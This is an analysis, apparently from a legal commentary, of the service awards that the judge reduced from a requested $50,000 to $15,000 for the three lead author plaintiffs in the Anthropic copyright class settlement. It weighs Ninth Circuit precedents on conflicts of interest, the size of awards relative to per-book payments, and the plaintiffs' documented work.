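A lead plaintiff is supposed to judge a settlement as an ordinary class member would. A large service award makes that harder. An author who has three books on the Works List and splits the money evenly with the publishers would have lost $1,500 if Anthropic had paid $2,000 a book instead of $3,000. If the settlement had collapsed, the author would have lost their whole share and the chance of a $50,000 award. An author thinking only about money should therefore prefer a poor settlement now to a small chance of a better one later.

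In *Radcliffe v. Experian* (2013), a case about credit reports that wrongly listed debts as unpaid after bankruptcy, the $45 million settlement offered up to $5,000 to lead plaintiffs who supported it. Most class members who filed claims would have received about $26, and those who could show actual harm would have received $150 to $750. Some lead plaintiffs objected to the settlement, which meant giving up the award. The Ninth Circuit overturned the judge's approval of the settlement. It held that requiring lead plaintiffs to support the settlement had set their interests against those of the class, and that neither they nor the lawyers who agreed to the condition had adequately represented the class.

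In *Rodriguez*, the conflict began before there was any settlement. When five of the lead plaintiffs hired their lawyers, the lawyers promised to request service awards that would rise with the amount recovered, up to $75,000 for a recovery of $10 million or more. Those five therefore had no extra reason to hold out for more than $10 million. The case settled for $49 million. The Ninth Circuit let the settlement stand because two other lead plaintiffs had made no such agreement, but it sent the question of the lawyers' fee back to the trial judge. The judge then denied the firm any fee, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 2012.

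The Anthropic settlement avoided the mistake in *Radcliffe*. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* provides for awards of up to $50,000, subject to the judge's approval, and does not require the lead plaintiffs to support the settlement. The judge was to decide on the awards separately, and the settlement would remain in force whatever she decided.

That does not fully remove the conflict. All three authors signed the agreement on 5 September 2025, so they knew about the possible $50,000 when they filed statements supporting the settlement later that month. Martínez-Olguín then counted those statements among the work that justified an award. A lead plaintiff who had come to dislike the settlement would have had less such work to show.

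There is no sign that money influenced any of the three lead plaintiffs, and the settlement was good enough that an author with no prospect of an award could easily have supported it. In a weaker settlement, though, a judge should be reluctant to treat the lead plaintiffs' support as independent evidence of fairness, and even more reluctant to pay them for that support.

### How judges choose an amount

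The Ninth Circuit set out the main considerations in *Staton v. Boeing* (2003):

- what the lead plaintiff did to protect the class, and how much the class benefited
- how much time and effort this took
- whether the plaintiff reasonably feared retaliation at work
- how many people would receive awards, and how large the awards were compared with the settlement

In *Staton*, the court rejected a settlement of race discrimination claims that gave more than 200 selected employees far larger payments than everyone else. It worried more about a favored group taking a large part of the money than about a few people being paid for real work.

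Judges in the Northern District of California often presume that a $5,000 award is reasonable and ask for more justification for larger ones. The figure is not based on the value of a lead plaintiff's time, and it does not rise with inflation. Judges were already using it in 2009, when $5,000 had the buying power of more than $7,000 today.

Many judges also compare the award with an ordinary class member's recovery. A high ratio is a useful warning of divided loyalty, but relying on it penalizes lead plaintiffs when each person has lost only a little. In a 2015 case about online DVD rentals, the Ninth Circuit upheld awards of $5,000 to each of nine lead plaintiffs, although other class members received $12. Each award was more than 400 times as large as an ordinary payment, but together they came to $45,000, or 0.17 percent of the fund.

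By coincidence, Martínez-Olguín's three awards also total $45,000, or 0.003 percent of the Anthropic fund. The table uses a payment of about $3,136 per book and the 440,490 claimed works she cited in July.

| Award to each lead plaintiff | Compared with the payment for one book | Cost of all three awards per claimed work |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (often presumed reasonable) | 1.6 times | 3 cents |
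| $15,000 (awarded) | about 5 times | 10 cents |
| $50,000 (requested) | about 16 times | 34 cents |

The ratios double for an author who splits the payment equally with a publisher, and they are lower for anyone with several books on the list.

### What Bartz, Graeber and Johnson did

Bartz wrote that she had put "many hours" into the lawsuit. She gave Anthropic thousands of pages of documents and searched through ten years of contracts and correspondence to answer its questions accurately. Graeber described repeated overnight flights across the country for meetings, depositions and hearings. Johnson reported hundreds of hours of calls with the lawyers. Class Counsel cited these details in their March motion for final approval as evidence that the three had represented the class well.

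Lieff Cabraser's press release *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025) includes longer extracts. Graeber recalled calling to offer to join the case as soon as he heard about the piracy, and said that representing the class became his "top job," whatever his other deadlines. Bartz promised to help other authors understand the settlement. Johnson wrote mostly about why the case mattered to him, and described the settlement as an important moment for the principle "that it's wrong to steal." Class counsel chose these passages for publicity, so the extracts are better evidence of the authors' commitment than of how much work each one did.

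Some of the work went beyond what lead plaintiffs normally do. According to *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys’ Fees*, the three commented on the claim form so that other authors could understand it, checked the method for compiling the Works List and examined the plan for dividing the money. Working authors were well placed to do this because they know how publishing contracts divide income and where a form written by lawyers is likely to confuse people. Some 90,000 authors had to fill in the claim form.

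Martínez-Olguín accepted all of this, writing that the three "treated their responsibilities to the Class as their jobs." She found that they had reviewed court filings, answered extensive requests for evidence, sat for depositions and traveled to San Francisco for several hearings. They had also played a large part in negotiating the settlement, edited the notices to class members and talked to other authors about the terms.

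### The case for $50,000

Class counsel argued that the three authors had taken their duties exceptionally seriously and had borne the burden of being the first plaintiffs to win large-scale relief for copyright owners "in the age of AI." Counsel cited larger awards in two cases with very large settlements: $125,000 each in *College Athlete NIL*, and $80,000 and $120,000 in *High-Tech Employee*.

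They also pointed out that neither Anthropic nor any class member had opposed the awards. Anthropic's silence means little, because it had agreed in the settlement that the lead plaintiffs should receive up to $50,000 each, though it kept the right to challenge the lawyers' fees. The awards cost Anthropic nothing extra, since they came out of a fund it had already promised to pay.

The silence of class members is only slightly more informative, because the awards would cost them 34 cents per book, less than the postage for an objection. Larson, the one class member who wrote about the awards, supported them only in part.

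### Why the judge allowed $15,000

Martínez-Olguín called the $50,000 awards "unreasonable." She explained that a high award may be justified where lead plaintiffs risk retaliation, as in *High-Tech*. The lead plaintiffs there had sued some of the most powerful employers in their industry, and each risked being unable to find or keep a job. She found that the authors had shown no comparable risk.

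The distinction is sound but limited. None of the three authors worked for Anthropic, and their publishers were on the same side of the case. An author who sues an AI company may attract hostile attention online, but is unlikely to lose a book contract over it.

But retaliation is only one reason for a service award. *Rodriguez*, which the judge had just quoted, also mentions financial and reputational risk. If the lead plaintiffs had lost, the court could have ordered them, but not other class members, to pay Anthropic's lawyers, who came from several large firms. A judge would probably not have imposed those costs on authors who lost a reasonable case in an unsettled area of law, and their own lawyers may have agreed to cover them. Still, the possible bill was many times $50,000. Class counsel's brief did not mention this risk, so the judge can hardly be blamed for not addressing it.

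The court's guidelines ask lead plaintiffs for evidence of the value they provided, the risks they took, the time they spent and any other justification for an award. Class counsel's brief quoted all four but described no particular risk. Judge Martínez-Olguín did not mention risk when she listed what the lead plaintiffs had shown.

She did not explain how she arrived at $15,000. She cited no case with an award of that size and did not mention the $5,000 presumption or compare the award with the payment for a book. She did not discuss the $125,000 awards in *College Athlete NIL*, the larger and more recent of class counsel's two examples. Her findings about the authors' work would have supported $10,000 or $25,000 just as well.

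*High-Tech* helps class counsel more than she allowed if the awards are compared with what ordinary class members received. That settlement paid $415 million to about 64,000 employees, or roughly $6,400 each before deductions. Awards of $80,000 and $120,000 were therefore about 12 and 19 times the average share. In the Anthropic settlement, $50,000 was 15 times the share for one claimed book, also before deductions. The larger award in *High-Tech* went to Michael Devine, whose opposition helped persuade Judge Koh to reject the first settlement. His award is good evidence against the worry that service awards only reward lead plaintiffs who go along with their lawyers.

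### Was $15,000 too little?

The reduction saved the class only 24 cents per claimed work, which is a weak reason for it. But judges have other reasons to examine service awards closely. The money belongs to class members who never agreed to the payment, and lawyers could promise large awards to recruit compliant plaintiffs. Approving $50,000 because it is trivial in a $1.5 billion settlement also makes it easier for lawyers to request that amount in a $5 million settlement, where three such awards would take 3 percent of the fund.

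However, $15,000 is low pay for what the judge said these authors had done. Johnson spent hundreds of hours on the phone. If that means at least 200 hours, his award comes to at most $75 an hour, without counting the time he spent on his deposition, traveling and finding documents. The full $50,000 would have been at most $250 an hour. Class counsel earned an average of about $2,950 an hour, so the three service awards combined equal what they earned in about 15 hours.

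The risk of being paid nothing was one of the judge's reasons for giving the lawyers 3.75 times their normal rates. The lead plaintiffs took that risk with their time too, but she did not mention it when she set their awards. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the lawyers had the specialized skills, advanced the expenses and did most of the work that produced the settlement. Unlike the lawyers, the lead plaintiffs are also paid for their own books, and the publicity may help to sell more of them.

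Awards of $25,000 or $30,000 would have been easy to defend on the judge's own findings. They would have reduced the payment for each claimed work by no more than about 20 cents, and they would still have been far below the awards in *High-Tech*. The lead plaintiffs could have made a stronger case for them by recording their time, as lawyers must when they want to be paid. The passages that class counsel quoted from the three authors contain no totals, only phrases like "many hours" and "hundreds of hours." With a simple log, the judge could have multiplied the hours by a reasonable rate, and anyone who disagreed with the result could have said whether they disputed the hours or the rate.

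None of the lead plaintiffs appealed. The settlement agreement entitled them to their $15,000 within ten business days of the settlement taking effect, which meant by 3 September 2026. That deadline was more than 11 weeks before the first payments to other authors.
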